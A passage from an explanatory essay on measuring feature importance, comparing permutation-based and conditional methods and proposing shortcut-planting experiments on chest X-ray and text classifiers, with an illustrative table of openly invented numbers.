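The first alternative needs a model of the data, and the other three need a new predictor. In the simulation, all four ranked the features in the same order. In real data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important with ordinary shuffling, but quite unimportant when a new model was fitted to the shuffled data.

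But the alternatives measure something different from a model's reliance on a feature, and a linear model makes this clear. The weight β of a feature x is exactly how much the model uses it. If x has a correlation ρ with one other feature and none with the rest, the expected increase in squared error over n rows is

ordinary shuffling: 2β² × n × Var(x)

realistic replacement: 2β² × n × Var(x) × (1 − ρ²)

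Ordinary shuffling therefore ranks features measured on the same scale by the size of their weights, even when they are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, realistic replacement gives x only 19% of the importance that shuffling does, because the other feature can supply most of the same information. Fitting a new model reduces the importance by the same factor. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this reduction and suggest dividing by the factor to correct for it, but this is exact only for linear models.

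They are therefore right that extrapolation is a danger, but their argument doesn't show that the extra model has to replace the one being examined. The original predictor can stay unchanged if the removed values are replaced with realistic ones. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, renew the objection to ordinary shuffling and propose several alternatives, including a measure of conditional reliance. Similarly, for images and text, an auditor can fill the gaps with generated content without retraining the classifier. The result then depends on the quality of the generator, and features with close substitutes still get low scores.

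### Planting a shortcut

One could measure a change in reliance directly by planting a feature in the data and testing how strongly each network uses it, without masking anything in the test. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) used a suitable design with chest X-rays and five labels. It could be adapted as follows:

1. Assign a symbol to each label. Stamp symbols on 90% of the training images. On nine-tenths of the stamped images, use the symbols of the labels that apply. On the rest, use the symbols of the labels that don't.
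2. Train a standard classifier on these images, and make two copies of it.
3. Fine-tune one copy on the same images with random masks, and the other for equally long without masks.
4. Test all three classifiers on two sets of whole images for each label. In the "shortcut" set, the symbol appears on every image that has the label. In the "adversarial" set, it appears on every image that doesn't.
5. Subtract the accuracy on the adversarial set from the accuracy on the shortcut set. A large gap means heavy reliance on the symbol.

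With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Classifier | Shortcut set | Adversarial set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96% | 36% | 60 |
| Copy fine-tuned without masks | 96% | 38% | 58 |
| Copy fine-tuned with masks | 92% | 67% | 25 |

Here, training on masked inputs would have more than halved the reliance on the symbol, so the masked copy would be a poor model on which to test explanations of the standard classifier. If the masked copy's gap were 57 instead, it would have kept its reliance on the symbol, and any difference between the two models' deletion scores for the symbol would come mainly from how they respond to masks. The experiment would need several seeds, because the seed alone can change reliance.

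The result is hard to predict. Masks that sometimes hide the whole symbol force the network to learn more from the anatomy, which could make the symbol less important. Scattered single-pixel masks would rarely hide a whole symbol but might destroy fine anatomical detail, which could make the symbol more important. The test would therefore have to use the same masks as the deletion method being examined.

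Adding a patch to images of the wrong class is more informative than deleting it from images of the right one. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a growing share of the dog photographs in CIFAR-10 carried a patch during training. The networks soon misclassified ships with the patch as dogs, but they still recognised dogs without it until nearly all the dogs in training had one. Deleting the patch from a dog would therefore often leave the prediction unchanged, even when adding it to a ship makes the same network predict a dog.

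Planting a second shortcut would show whether masking shifts a classifier's reliance from one feature to another, as the bird photographs suggest it might. *MiMu* (2025) found that image classifiers rely on different shortcuts to different degrees, and measured this using test images with a random background, a random watermark or both.

For text classifiers, a similar test can use words already in the data. *UNMASK* (2026) examines texts that contain a word associated with one label but have a different label. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often for these texts than for texts without the word, it probably relies on the word. Running this comparison before and after masked fine-tuning would show whether the reliance had changed. The comparison uses only predictions on whole texts, so an auditor with enough labelled texts could also run it on a deployed system.
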